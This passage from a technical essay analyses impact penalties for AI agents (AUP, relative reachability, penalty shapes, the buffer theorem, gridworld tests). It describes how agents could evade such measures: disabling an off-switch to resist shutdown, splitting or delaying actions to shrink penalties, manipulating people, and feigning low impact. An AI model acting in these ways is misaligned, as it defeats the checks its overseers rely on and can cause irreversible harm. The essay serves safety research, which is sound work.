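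The numbers needn't be so extreme. Suppose the designer multiplies every utility in the five-plan table by 100 but leaves the penalty at I/10. Plan A now scores 49.9, C scores 79.1 and K scores 90, so the agent switches from the most careful plan to K, the catastrophe. Under a quadratic penalty, the agent would choose C, because K would score exactly zero. But a large enough utility would outweigh the quadratic penalty as well.

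TurnTrout replied that he bounded utility between 0 and 1 in his analysis. Armstrong and Levinstein had also bounded it. Doing nothing has no impact, so it scores at least 0. A plan's utility is at most 1, so a plan with impact I scores at most 1 − I/R. If I is greater than R, that score is negative, so the agent would rather do nothing.

A linear penalty on a bounded utility therefore implicitly caps impact at R. With R = 10, the agent will never choose a plan with an impact above 10, even though no rule forbids it. Every penalty of the form (I/R)^p sets the same cap, since each equals 1 at R and more than 1 beyond it. These penalties differ only in how much they deduct below R. Hobson's plan would score worse than doing nothing at any R below 10^50.

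The implied cap is usually tighter than R, because doing nothing is rarely the agent's best alternative. If the best low-impact plan scores s under a linear penalty, even a plan with the maximum utility of 1 must have an impact below R(1 − s) to beat it. In the five-plan table, A scores 0.40, so the limit is 6. A flaw in the measure therefore had to bring K's measured impact below 6 before the linear agent would choose K.

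Armstrong and Levinstein also asked that performance close to the maximum should not be too hard to achieve. This matters because an agent has little left to gain from a drastic plan if a low-impact plan already performs almost perfectly. Under the same formula, a plan with an impact of 1 and a utility of 0.95 would score 0.85, and no plan with an impact above 1.5 could beat it.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has a similar implied cap on each action. Suppose AUP divides the total penalty for a plan's actions by R, with utility between 0 and 1 and no penalty for doing nothing. Each action's penalty is an average of absolute changes, so it can't be negative, and later actions can't reduce the total. If a single action has a penalty greater than R, every plan that includes it scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, so the agent will never take that action, whatever it expects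 to gain. It might be able to get the same result by splitting the action into smaller parts, depending on how the penalties add up.

The result bears on the worry that an agent will resist shutdown. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that someone will switch it off, after which it could achieve none of its three auxiliary goals. Disabling the switch would make all three fully achievable. This would raise the attainable values by 0.95 on average, so the penalty is 0.95. Dividing it by R = 0.5 gives a deduction of 1.9, which is more than the highest utility the agent could get, so it leaves the switch alone. With R = 2 the deduction would be only 0.475, and an agent with enough to gain would disable the switch.

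As that last case shows, the bound on utility protects people only if R is smaller than the impact of the things they want to prevent. TurnTrout proves in the same post that, for a large enough R, the agent picks a plan with the highest utility, as if there were no penalty. In the five-plan table, this happens at R = 455.

The bound also has to hold for the agent's total reward, not just its reward at each step. TurnTrout notes that in reinforcement learning, "utility" would be the discounted total of an optimal policy's reward, and "impact" would be the discounted total of its penalties. With a reward of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward can reach 100. The implied cap on the total penalty is then 100R rather than R, unless the designer rescales the reward.

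### Penalties that begin or end at a limit

A designer can also penalize impact only above a limit T, with a penalty that rises gradually, or make the penalty grow without bound as impact approaches T from below. Optimization theorists have studied such designs for decades, because an algorithm can often handle a penalty more easily than a hard limit. Suppose again that each extra unit of impact adds k to utility, with k = 0.02 and T = 10.

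A **linear excess penalty** is zero up to T and then adds c for every unit above it. If c is greater than k, the penalty for each unit past T exceeds the gain, so the agent stops at exactly 10. Making c a hundred times larger doesn't change where it stops. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimization, calls such a penalty exact because it gives the same answer as the hard limit once its slope exceeds the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which here is k. If c is below k, the penalty doesn't hold the agent at T at all, and the agent keeps going for as long as each unit still brings 0.02.

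The theorem in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* is about small steps away from the limit. An agent that compares all its plans may also consider large steps, so the slope has to exceed the steepest average gain from T to any plan beyond it. With the four plans from before and T = 50, moving from the small plan to the middle plan gains only about 0.001 of utility per unit. A slope of 0.002 exceeds that rate, but the agent would still choose the large plan, which gains 0.45 for 50 more units, or 0.009 per unit.

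A **quadratic excess penalty** is zero up to T and (μ/2)(I − T)² above it, where μ sets its strength. Its slope is zero at T, so the first small step past the limit adds almost no penalty while utility is still rising. The agent settles at T + k/μ, which is 11 when μ = 0.02 and 10.1 when μ = 0.2. A larger μ brings the agent closer to the limit, but the agent always stays above it.

No smooth penalty with a free zone can avoid this overshoot. The penalty is flat below T, so if it has no corner or jump at T, it must be nearly flat just above T. If utility is still rising there, the agent gains by going a little further. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives a short proof of the same point for a limit that the solution has to meet exactly. A designer who wants the agent to stop exactly at T therefore needs a penalty that has a corner or jump there, or one that starts before T.

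According to the chapter, a very large μ also makes the quadratic penalty hard for many standard algorithms to minimize. If μ is too small, there may be no stopping point. In one of the chapter's examples, the benefit grows with the square of the distance travelled and outgrows the penalty for any μ below 10, so the solution goes to infinity. Hobson likewise objects that an unbounded utility can grow faster than the penalty.

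A **logarithmic barrier** starts before T. One version deducts

f(I) = (1/t) · log(T/(T − I))

which is zero at no impact, rises smoothly and becomes infinite at T. Here t is a positive number, log is the natural logarithm, and a larger t makes the barrier weaker except very close to the limit. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, describe the barrier as a smooth approximation of a hard limit. They compare the result to a balance of forces. The objective pushes towards the limit while the barrier pushes back with a force inversely proportional to the remaining distance. The agent comes to rest where the forces are equal, which is the marginal rule again.

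The agent therefore stops 1/(tk) below the limit, at 9 when t = 50 and at 9.9 when t = 500. Boyd and colleagues also show that, when the problem is convex, a single barrier makes the result worse by at most 1/t compared with the hard limit. At t = 50 that bound is 0.02 of utility, exactly what the agent gives up by stopping one unit short.

In the five-plan table, with T = 10, the agent chooses A under a barrier with t = 1, B with t = 5 and C with t = 50. It switches from B to C at a t of about 18. As with the power family, the boundary incentive returns once the penalty is weak enough over most of the range, but the agent never chooses K for any t.

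The three designs respond differently when the task offers more utility per unit of impact than the designer expected.

| Penalty, with T = 10 | Agent's impact at k = 0.02 | Agent's impact at k = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear excess, c = 0.05 | 10 | no stopping point |
| Quadratic excess, μ = 0.02 | 11 | 15 |
| Logarithmic barrier, t = 50 | 9 | 9.8 |

The linear excess penalty holds the agent exactly at the limit until the gain per unit exceeds c, after which it no longer restrains the agent. Under the quadratic penalty, the agent exceeds the limit by an amount proportional to the gain per unit. Only the barrier keeps the agent inside the limit in both cases, but the margin shrinks from 1 unit to 0.2 when the agent has more to gain from using it up. None of the three penalties prevents serious harm if it begins at 8.

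When outcomes follow a bell curve, every plan has some chance of reaching T, and under the barrier even a tiny chance makes a plan's expected score infinitely bad. A cap that forbids any chance of crossing has the same problem. *Constrained Optimization Algorithms*, a set of course notes, classes the barrier as an interior method because it is defined only inside the limit. The quadratic excess penalty is an exterior method, defined everywhere. If bad luck pushed an agent's impact to 10.5, the quadratic excess penalty would still give it a reason to limit further damage, but under the barrier its plans would have no defined score.

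## How penalties add up over many actions

An agent carries out a plan as a series of actions, so the designer must decide whether to apply the penalty shape f to each action's impact or to the total. A linear penalty often gives the same result either way. With a cutoff or a quadratic penalty, this choice can determine whether the penalty restrains the agent at all.

A cutoff of 10 on each action lets the agent take ten actions with an impact of 9 each, for a combined impact of 90, without a penalty. If the cutoff applies to the total instead, the agent crosses it with the second action. The agent still has an incentive to go up to the limit, but it can do so only once instead of with every action.

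### Splitting an impact into smaller actions

A quadratic penalty on each action gives the agent an incentive to split its impact across many actions. Under (I/10)², a single action with an impact of 9 incurs a penalty of 0.81. Nine actions with an impact of 1 each incur a total of 0.09, and ninety actions with an impact of 0.1 each incur 0.009. In general, dividing an impact equally among n actions divides the total penalty by n.

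Suppose the agent can split each of the plans from the first table into equal actions without losing any utility.

| Plan | Score as a single action | Score in actions of impact 1 | Score in actions of impact 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, impact 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.499 |
| B, impact 4 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.696 |
| C, impact 9 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.791 |
| K, impact 100 | −99.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 |

The agent chooses B if every plan is a single action, C if it can use actions of impact 1, and the catastrophic plan K if it can use actions of impact 0.1. Splitting a plan into small actions makes the quadratic penalty act like a weak linear one. When every action has impact s, each unit of impact adds s/100 to the penalty, as it would under a linear penalty with R = 100/s. At s = 0.1, R is 1,000, well above the 455 at which the linear agent switches to K. If a designer lets the agent act in steps a tenth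 of the size, the penalty becomes ten times weaker, even though its formula is the same.

Delay can limit the splitting. Suppose the utility arrives with the last action and loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, while the penalties keep their full value. The agent then does best by dividing C into about eleven actions. It never chooses K, because dividing K into enough actions to make the total penalty small would delay the utility until little of it was left.

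When impacts add up, an agent can't reduce a linear penalty by splitting an impact across several actions. With a penalty of I/10, the total penalty for an impact of 9 is 0.9 whether it comes from one action or ninety. Relative reachability adds up this way for irreversible losses. In the room of breakable vases, breaking the first vase is a deviation of 0.5 and breaking the second adds 0.25, which together equal the 0.75 for breaking both at once. If the designer squared each action's deviation, the penalty would be 0.56 for breaking both at once but only 0.31 for breaking them one at a time.

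Splitting an action into smaller ones can lower the total penalty if the penalty f is convex and starts at zero, unless f is linear, as it is in AUP and RR. By the definition of convexity, the curve between zero and I never rises above the straight line from zero to f(I). An action with an impact of I/n therefore incurs a penalty of at most f(I)/n, and n such actions incur at most f(I) in total. If f is strictly convex, the total is less than f(I).

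A finite cutoff on each action can also reward combining actions. If a task requires two acts that the agent can't divide, each with an impact of 11, the penalty is 2M for doing them separately but M for doing both as a single action of impact 22.

### How the 2018 version of AUP adds up penalties

Turner's 2018 design for AUP, which came before *Conservative Agency*, calculates a penalty for each action in a plan and adds up the penalties. To calculate each one, the agent predicts how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal if it followed the plan until just before the action and then did nothing until the plan would have ended. It compares this with how well it could pursue the goal if it also took the action before doing nothing. The action's penalty is a weighted sum of the absolute differences over all the goals. The agent divides the plan's total penalty by its impact allowance (a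 budget N times a reference amount called ImpactUnit) and subtracts the result from its utility.

For example, an agent might plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, with only one auxiliary goal. With invented numbers, that goal's attainable value might be 0.80 if the agent does nothing, 0.70 if it only opens the door, 0.75 if it opens the door and walks, and 0.60 if it completes the plan. The three actions change the value by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, for a total of 0.30. If the designer treated the whole plan as one action, the change would be only 0.20, because the gain from walking would offset part of the losses.

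This is an example of the triangle inequality:

|a − c| ≤ |a − b| + |b − c|

By the triangle inequality, a route from a to c through b can't be shorter than the direct route. The inequality applies here because the comparisons form a chain, with the value after opening the door ending one and starting the next. Splitting a plan into smaller actions can therefore raise the total penalty but never lower it. RR's rule of counting only losses also satisfies this inequality.

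AUP's implied cap on a single action also holds if the agent splits the action into smaller steps that lead to the same result. The penalties for those steps add up to at least the penalty for the single action, so the plan also scores below zero. This protection depends on the penalty being linear. If the designer squared each change, a loss of 0.3 would incur a penalty of 0.09 in one action but only 0.05 if split into losses of 0.2 and 0.1.

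Adding up the penalties in each plan doesn't limit the total penalty if the agent keeps making new plans. Suppose pressing a button offers an expected utility of 0.5 and adds a penalty of 0.1. The agent would never plan to press the button more than five times, because the penalties would exceed 0.5. But if the first press is unlucky and the next plan counts only future penalties, another press again looks worth 0.4, and the agent may keep pressing until it learns that the button doesn't work. After twenty presses, the total penalty would be 2, more than any plan could be worth.

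The 2018 design prevents this with a running total called PastImpacts. The agent subtracts PastImpacts from the score of any plan that includes an action, but not from the score of doing nothing from then on. After four failed presses, PastImpacts is 0.4, so a fifth press scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, which is no better than doing nothing, and after five failures the agent stops.

The exception for doing nothing is essential because subtracting PastImpacts from every option wouldn't affect the agent's choice. An agent that had crossed a cutoff was free to switch to K for the same reason.

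PastImpacts lowers the score of every active plan equally, so it affects whether the agent acts but not which action it takes. With utility between 0 and 1, an agent whose scaled PastImpacts has reached 1 can't gain by acting, so it stops. It may stop halfway through a task, and it won't clean up after itself, even if stopping there does more harm than finishing.

Turner also proved that an agent can't cancel a penalty by undoing the action later. No action's penalty is negative, so a further action can't reduce the total.

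The proof doesn't rule out preparations that reduce a later penalty. If people would react strongly to an agent's next action, the agent could first weaken their reaction. It might also accept one penalty for restricting its own future actions, so that its later actions have less effect on which goals it could achieve.

### Slow change and delayed effects

The stepwise inaction baseline starts again from the current state after every action, so anything the agent has already changed becomes part of the next baseline. After ninety changes of 0.1 in the same direction, the world is 9 units from where it would have been without the agent, but the next change still has a measured impact of only 0.1.

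A linear penalty of I/10 counts all of this slow change, at 0.01 per action and 0.9 in total. A quadratic penalty on each action counts almost none of it, and a cutoff at 10 on each action counts none. The stepwise baseline therefore works poorly with a penalty shape that barely penalizes small impacts, because neither measures the total change.

Even a linear penalty doesn't stop slow change if the reward for each action exceeds its penalty. Suppose an action has an impact of 0.1, a reward of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.01. The agent gains by taking it 1,000 times, for a total impact of 100, the same as K's. A bound on the agent's total reward would prevent this.

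Measured against a baseline in which the agent never acted, the impact would be the full 9 units. But Krakovna and colleagues' general formula subtracts the penalty at every time step, so this baseline would penalize the agent repeatedly for the same effect. Under I/10, an effect with an impact of 1 that lasts for 50 steps incurs a total penalty of 5, compared with 0.1 under the stepwise baseline. *Attainable Utility Preservation* explains that an agent which rescued a vase would keep incurring the penalty for as long as the vase stayed unbroken.

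A comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* noted that the stepwise baseline avoids these repeated penalties, but warned that an agent that isn't penalized for how people react to its actions has a reason to manipulate them into making changes for it.

Inaction rollouts address this in part. A rollout is a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state onwards, including how people would react. The agent compares a rollout that starts after its action with one that starts after it has done nothing instead. The version of AUP in *Conservative Agency* compares the two at a single later time step, so it can miss anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over the whole rollout, with less weight on later steps:

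RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ V(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s, V is the attainable value of a goal or the reachability of a state, and the sum runs over every k from 0 upwards.

Suppose V is 1 while a vase is intact and 0 after it breaks, and γ is 0.9. The agent puts the vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. If the agent had left the vase alone, the rollout value would be 1. With the vase on the belt, it is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, so the agent incurs a penalty for a change of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase there, before the vase breaks.

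The discount factor γ determines how much delayed damage counts toward the penalty. If a vase would break after 50 steps, the measured change is 0.005 at γ = 0.9 but about 0.61 at γ = 0.99. An agent can therefore lower its penalty by causing the same damage later.

With rollouts, the agent also gets no credit for preventing harm it has set in motion. One step after the agent puts the vase on the belt, doing nothing has a rollout value of 0.1, and taking the vase off would bring the value back to 1. RR doesn't penalize that gain, but it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty of 0.81 either. AUP penalizes the gain as a further change of 0.90, so the agent gets a larger total penalty for putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again than for leaving it to break.

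In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argued that some undoing is desirable. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it on the way out, but under the stepwise baseline the open door already counts as normal. They considered a compromise in which the agent chooses its behaviour for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. Within that window, the agent has a reason to close the door. But it may also have a reason to put the rescued vase back, and effects that appear after the window still escape the penalty. Naiff and Goel thought that undoing recent changes was less dangerous than undoing old ones, because other people may have made decisions that depend on the old ones.

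### Applying a convex penalty to the total

A designer can remove the reward for splitting by applying the quadratic penalty to the agent's total impact. If the total so far is X, an action with an impact of i costs

((X + i)² − X²)/100

Nine actions with an impact of 1 each then receive penalties of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.17. These add up to 0.81, the same as the penalty for a single action with an impact of 9.

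The penalty for an action now depends on what the agent did before it. A chore with a utility of 0.05 and an impact of 1 is worth doing when the running total of impact is 0 or 1. At a total of 2, the penalty for the chore equals its utility, and at 9 the penalty is 0.19. An agent may refuse a harmless request because of an unrelated job it did earlier, or turn down small jobs to keep the total low for a large one. Standard reinforcement learning methods also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, so the designer would have to include the running total in the state.

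The closest published method is the distance-impact penalty in *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022). Griffin, Skalse and colleagues proved that the size of this penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment. Naiff and Goel describe the penalty at each step as the agent's discounted distance from the baseline after the action, minus its distance before the action. Without discounting, an agent whose distance goes from 0 to 3, then to 7 and back to 5 incurs penalties of 3, 4 and −2. These add up to 5, its final distance, because the intermediate distances cancel out.

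The terms still cancel if the designer replaces each distance with f(distance), although this extension is derived here and is not part of the original proof. Under the quadratic penalty, the penalties for the three steps are 0.09, 0.40 and −0.24. They add up to 0.25, which is the penalty for a final distance of 5, so the agent can't lower its total penalty by splitting its impact over several actions.

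The negative amount lowers the agent's total penalty when it moves back towards the baseline, which restores the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. A strictly convex penalty makes that incentive stronger when the total is high. Undoing one unit lowers the penalty by 0.17 at a distance of 9 but only 0.03 at a distance of 2, whereas a linear penalty of I/10 always falls by 0.10. The designer could instead add up the size of every change, so that the total in the example is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 and the penalty is 0.81. This removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but also its reason to close the door.

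The designer must also choose the period over which to count the total. If the count never restarts, the agent described above does two chores, is indifferent to doing a third, and refuses any more. If the count restarts every day, the agent does at least two chores a day, or 730 a year.

Each restart also lets the agent reduce its penalty again by splitting an impact across periods. An impact of 9 gets a penalty of 0.81 if it happens in one day, but a total of only 0.09 if it is spread evenly over nine days, the same as when the penalty applied to each action. A longer period makes this harder to exploit. Turner's 2018 design restarts PastImpacts after an epoch that should be far longer than the agent's plans, such as 100 years. Near the end of an epoch, an agent could still arrange for an effect to arrive after the restart, and Turner listed the weaker penalty on long-term effects at that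 stage as an unsolved flaw.

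## Setting the scale of the penalty

A graded penalty subtracts impact from utility, but the two have different units. Utility might count the parcels an agent delivers, for example, while relative reachability measures the share of states the agent puts out of reach. The designer therefore needs an exchange rate between them, which is the impact allowance R. Under a linear penalty with R = 10, the agent accepts up to 10 units of impact for each extra unit of utility. Lindner and colleagues note that the penalty weight λ, the inverse of R, generally has to both convert units and set how strict the penalty is.

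The right penalty weight λ depends on the size of the task rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same constant leaves the best policy under AUP unchanged. A weight that works for one task may therefore be far too small for another with larger rewards.

In the five-plan table, an agent under a linear penalty does nothing when R is below 2 and carries out the catastrophic plan K when R is above 455. Setting R too high is the more serious error because it may cause damage that nobody can undo, whereas a designer can see that an agent is doing nothing and raise R.

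A step-function cutoff doesn't need an exchange rate between impact and utility. The limit T is in units of impact, and the penalty's height M is in units of utility and only has to be large enough to outweigh any gain from exceeding T. The hard part is choosing T, because the designer has to know the level of measured impact at which harm begins.

A designer who knows where serious harm begins can also use a graded penalty safely. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a linear penalty keeps the agent's impact below R, so R = 8 is safe when serious harm begins at 8. But R = 8 is stricter than necessary, because the agent chooses plan A, and R could rise to 50 before it chose C, the first harmful plan. To find that out, the designer would have to know each plan's utility as well as its impact.

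### Deriving the weight from beliefs or limits

Lindner and colleagues suggest a Bayesian interpretation of λ. In Bayesian statistics, a person starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. In this interpretation, the penalty represents the prior belief that the world is best left alone, and λ controls how far the task reward can move the agent away from that belief. Turner and colleagues similarly say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer believes the reward might be.

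Neither paper turns this into a formula, but a simple model shows what a designer would have to estimate. Suppose the designer believes with probability p that the reward leaves out something important, and that in this case each unit of impact does harm worth h units of utility. A plan's expected value is then

u − p · h · I

so the right exchange rate is 1/R = p · h. With p = 0.1 and h = 0.5, R is 20 and the agent chooses plan B. With h = 0.1, R is 100 and it chooses C. The designer needs a figure for h, the harm from side effects that nobody has foreseen, and a fivefold error in it changes the plan. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to impact. If harm grows faster than impact, the same reasoning leads to a strictly convex penalty.

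Lindner and colleagues also describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier and suggest that a designer could use it to communicate hard limits. But to find the λ that matches a limit, the designer has to know how fast utility is rising at that limit. For the task with U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/4), a limit of 10 corresponds to R = 48.7, or to R = 97.5 if the task is worth half as much.

### Lowering the weight from a high start

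A designer who can't calculate the weight could look for it by experiment. Armstrong and Levinstein, who call the weight μ, considered starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and reducing it until the AI takes an action that helps with the task. They didn't think this was especially safe, because the AI might do nothing for a million steps and the next step might skip the range of safe weights and produce dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step size.

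The five-plan table shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer starts at μ = 10 and subtracts 1 each time. The agent does nothing at the first ten settings, then carries out K when μ reaches 0. With steps of 0.1, the agent does nothing at most settings, chooses A at the last few above zero, and chooses K at zero.

Halving μ works better here. If the designer starts at 1 and keeps halving, the agent first does nothing, then chooses A, B and C in turn, and stays with C for three settings before choosing K. The safe settings for μ run from 0.5 down to about 0.002, a small range when subtracting but one that takes almost eight halvings to cross.

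No step size helps if no setting is safe. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this might often happen, because any action by the AI could attract attention and affect economic policy or the future of AI. Suppose such attention adds 1,000 units of impact to every plan except doing nothing. Under a linear penalty, K then beats doing nothing at R = 1,100, while C would need 1,261, B 1,434 and A 2,002. As R rises, the agent therefore goes straight from doing nothing to K. A hard cap anywhere from 1,001 to just below 1,100 would still limit it to A, B or C, but the designer would have to find a range only 10% wide.

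Lindner and colleagues expect this problem in chaotic environments, where ordinary actions such as moving around can change the weather. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the consequences of what it does.

Changing the weight also can't correct a measure that ranks plans wrongly. If both reactions in the chemical plant are equally productive, the controller chooses the smaller, mostly toxic release at every positive λ below the value at which it shuts the plant down.

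Armstrong and Levinstein therefore looked for ways to exempt the effects people want and keep the penalty strict for everything else. In one of their examples, two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each calculates one coordinate, and its penalty counts only the impact it would have if the other AI were switched off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate adds little to the penalty. Both AIs give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can move around and discover that both are on. It also requires a separate design for each desired effect, which a general exchange rate would avoid.

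### Measuring impact in paperclips

Turner's 2018 design for AUP sets the scale by comparison with a small, familiar action. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. ImpactUnit is the penalty AUP calculates for sending the signal. The designer chooses N and sets the impact allowance R to N × ImpactUnit. With utility between 0 and 1, the agent therefore won't adopt a plan with more impact than N paperclips.

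The agent recalculates ImpactUnit at every step, so the scale can adjust to new circumstances. But a larger ImpactUnit makes every other penalty smaller, so an agent could gain by making the paperclip signal more disruptive. To prevent this, Turner's design adds a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any plan can be worth, to any action the agent expects to raise ImpactUnit. The designer can also calculate ImpactUnit for 50 similar actions and use the smallest value above zero that the agent has ever found. An estimate that is too low only makes the agent more cautious. If the current estimate is zero, every action gets the 1.01 penalty and the agent does nothing.

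In one of Turner's examples, the scale of the penalty determines whether the agent acts. The agent gets a utility of 1 for knocking over a bucket and painting a square. It has four auxiliary goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in a closet and being outside it. Painting makes one of the four unattainable, for a penalty of 0.25. With N = 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, the deduction is 0.5 and the agent paints the square. With an ImpactUnit of 0.2, the deduction would be 1.25 and the agent would do nothing.

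In the earlier shutdown example, disabling the off-switch had a penalty of 0.95. For one fixed scale to allow the painting and also guarantee that the agent left the switch alone, N × ImpactUnit would have to lie between 0.25 and 0.95.

Turner proposed starting with a small N and slowly increasing it. Nobody knows in advance which new plans the next increase will allow, so he wanted designers to stop as soon as the agent was useful. Each increase of 1 is proportionally smaller than the last, so going from 1 to 2 doubles the allowance but going from 100 to 101 adds only 1%. If ImpactUnit is 1 on the scale of the five-plan table, the agent first chooses A at N = 3, B at N = 16, C at N = 51 and K at N = 456. But if a flaw in the measure put ImpactUnit at 500, the agent would choose K at N = 1.

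### The buffer theorem

How large a step is safe depends on how much higher R has to be for a catastrophe than for a plan that does the task well enough. Turner proved a theorem about this in the same post that compares hard caps with linear penalties. Let R₁ be a value by which the agent is sure to have chosen a reasonable plan, and R₂ a value below which it can't choose a catastrophe. The agent has an α-buffer, for a positive α, if

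R₂ ≥ (1 + α) · R₁

With α = 1, a catastrophe requires at least twice the R that a reasonable plan requires. A designer who starts below R₁ and doubles R each time will therefore land in the safe range at least once.

The theorem assumes a linear penalty and a utility between 0 and 1. To use it, the designer has to estimate four quantities: the largest impact of a reasonable plan, the smallest impact of a catastrophe, and the utilities of the worst and best reasonable plans. The designer doesn't need to list every possible plan or know how much the task reward overvalues a catastrophe.

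In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the reasonable plans' utilities differ by 0.3. Let the reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. At R = 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the plan with a utility of 0.7 loses at most 0.3 to the penalty and still scores at least 0.4. No plan with a utility below 0.4 can score that high, so R₁ is 3.3.

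The simple version of the theorem compares a catastrophe with doing nothing. A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1 and an impact of at least 10, so it scores below zero for any R below 10. R₂ is therefore 10, three times R₁, and α is 2.

The refined version also requires a catastrophe to score higher than the reasonable plans. Switching from a reasonable plan to a catastrophe adds at least 9 units of impact and at most 0.6 of utility, so R must be at least 9/0.6 = 15. That is 4.5 times R₁, so α is 3.5 by Turner's definition. The post gives α as 4.5, which is the ratio 1 + α, but applies the definition correctly in a later exercise.

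Both versions depend on a large gap in impact. If r is the smallest catastrophic impact divided by the largest reasonable one, the ratios they guarantee are

simple: r · (b − w)

refined: (r − 1) · (b − w)/(1 − w)

where w and b are the utilities of the worst and best reasonable plans. If r were 3 instead of 10, the ratios would be 0.9 and 1.0, and the designer would have no buffer at all.

By the same reasoning, a hard cap guarantees a ratio of r, because a reasonable plan is available once the limit reaches the largest reasonable impact, and a catastrophe isn't available until the limit reaches the smallest catastrophic one. In Turner's example, r is 10, compared with a guaranteed ratio of 4.5 for the linear penalty. From the same four estimates, the linear penalty can never guarantee a higher ratio than the cap, since b − w can't exceed 1 − w. Turner acknowledged in the comments that the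 condition for a cap is nice and simple.

The linear penalty can do better on the actual ratio, as it does for K and A in the five-plan table. A designer who knew only the four estimates, with A, B and C as the reasonable plans, would get much smaller guarantees.

| | Linear penalty | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio guaranteed by the four estimates | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Actual ratio between K and A | 227.5 | 100 |

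The linear penalty has the larger actual ratio because A gives a lot of utility for very little impact. A designer who doesn't know the plans can't count on there being one like A. Both actual ratios also depend on K being the first harmful plan. If serious harm begins at an impact of 8, C is harmful too, and the ratios fall to 25 for the linear penalty and 9 for the cap.

A buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't give the designer a starting value for R. R = 1 might already be too high, depending on the units of the impact measure. Turner suggested starting with R at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it from there.

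### Whether designers would stop in time

Stuart Armstrong, in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, argued that there is no principled way to set how cautious an agent should be. His main example was a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from some top share of its actions instead of always taking the best one. If the share is tiny, the agent behaves like an ordinary maximizer, and if it includes everything, the agent acts at random. As the share shrinks between those extremes, results might improve steadily and then suddenly collapse at a point the designer doesn't know, and a setting that is necessary in one possible world might be disastrous in another.

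The same argument applies to a penalty weight. Suppose that in one possible world only plan C does the task well enough, so R has to be above 50, while in another, C causes serious harm, so R has to be below 50. No value of R works in both worlds. The buffer theorem doesn't help, because it requires one set of estimates that holds in every world the designer thinks possible. Here the largest reasonable impact and the smallest harmful one are both 9, so r is 1.

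A dangerous threshold need not show up as a large gap between the values an agent gives its options. One reader of Armstrong's post replied that it should, because an agent has to give its options values in order to rank them. In the five-plan table, however, utility rises by 0.20 from A to B and by the same amount from C to K. The measured impact jumps from 9 to 100, so a designer who checked each plan's impact before the agent carried it out would have a warning, provided the measure was accurate.

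Naiff and Goel doubted that designers could tell when they had left the safe range. The agent's score wouldn't show it, because the score of its chosen plan stays at about 0.78 as R passes 455, while the plan's impact jumps from 9 to 100. A cautious series of trials might not give any warning either. The agent always chooses C between R = 50 and R = 455, so a designer could raise R ninefold without seeing its behavior change. Testing in simulation would help, because a designer could go too far there without doing real damage. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing each version of an agent in progressively more realistic environments and with deliberately extreme inputs.

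Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, worried that if each increase in N made the agent more useful, its operators would be tempted to keep raising it. Turner agreed that his scheme invites this greedy reasoning, but he saw no reliable way to find the lowest useful and safe level automatically without building in human values. He also thought that raising N step by step was better than using a method with no adjustable budget, where nobody would know beforehand how much impact the method would allow.

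Turner also considered an agent that pretends to have little impact. He expected an agent with a small budget to do its best within that budget, because it wouldn't cooperate with versions of itself that had larger budgets. That reduces the risk of deception at the start, but it doesn't address Demski's concern that people would choose to raise the budget too far.

### A test of different weights in small gridworlds

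Turner and colleagues varied the weight in *Conservative Agency*. Their agents moved around small grids for at most 20 steps, and each of the five environments contained a possible side effect:

- **Options:** pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
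- **Interference:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent received a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The experimenters deducted 2 from its performance rating if it caused the side effect, but this deduction was not part of the agent's reward. The agent in the test of weights was "model-free", meaning it learned by trial and error without a model for looking ahead. It trained for 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. By default it had 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions and a λ of 0.67, or an R of about 1.5.

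When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode, so the agent lost all the auxiliary value it could have attained after doing nothing. AUP divides the penalty by that total value, so the penalty was exactly λ and the reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. Because of this division, the experimenters knew in advance that the useful range of λ ended at 1, even though the environments differed and the auxiliary rewards were random.

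Turner and colleagues had to find the lower end of the range for λ by trial. In Options, the agent began to cause side effects when λ was small. They concluded that a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. The experiment supports this conclusion for a crate in a grid, where the experimenters could see the side effect and start again, but it doesn't test Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about a sudden jump to a catastrophe.

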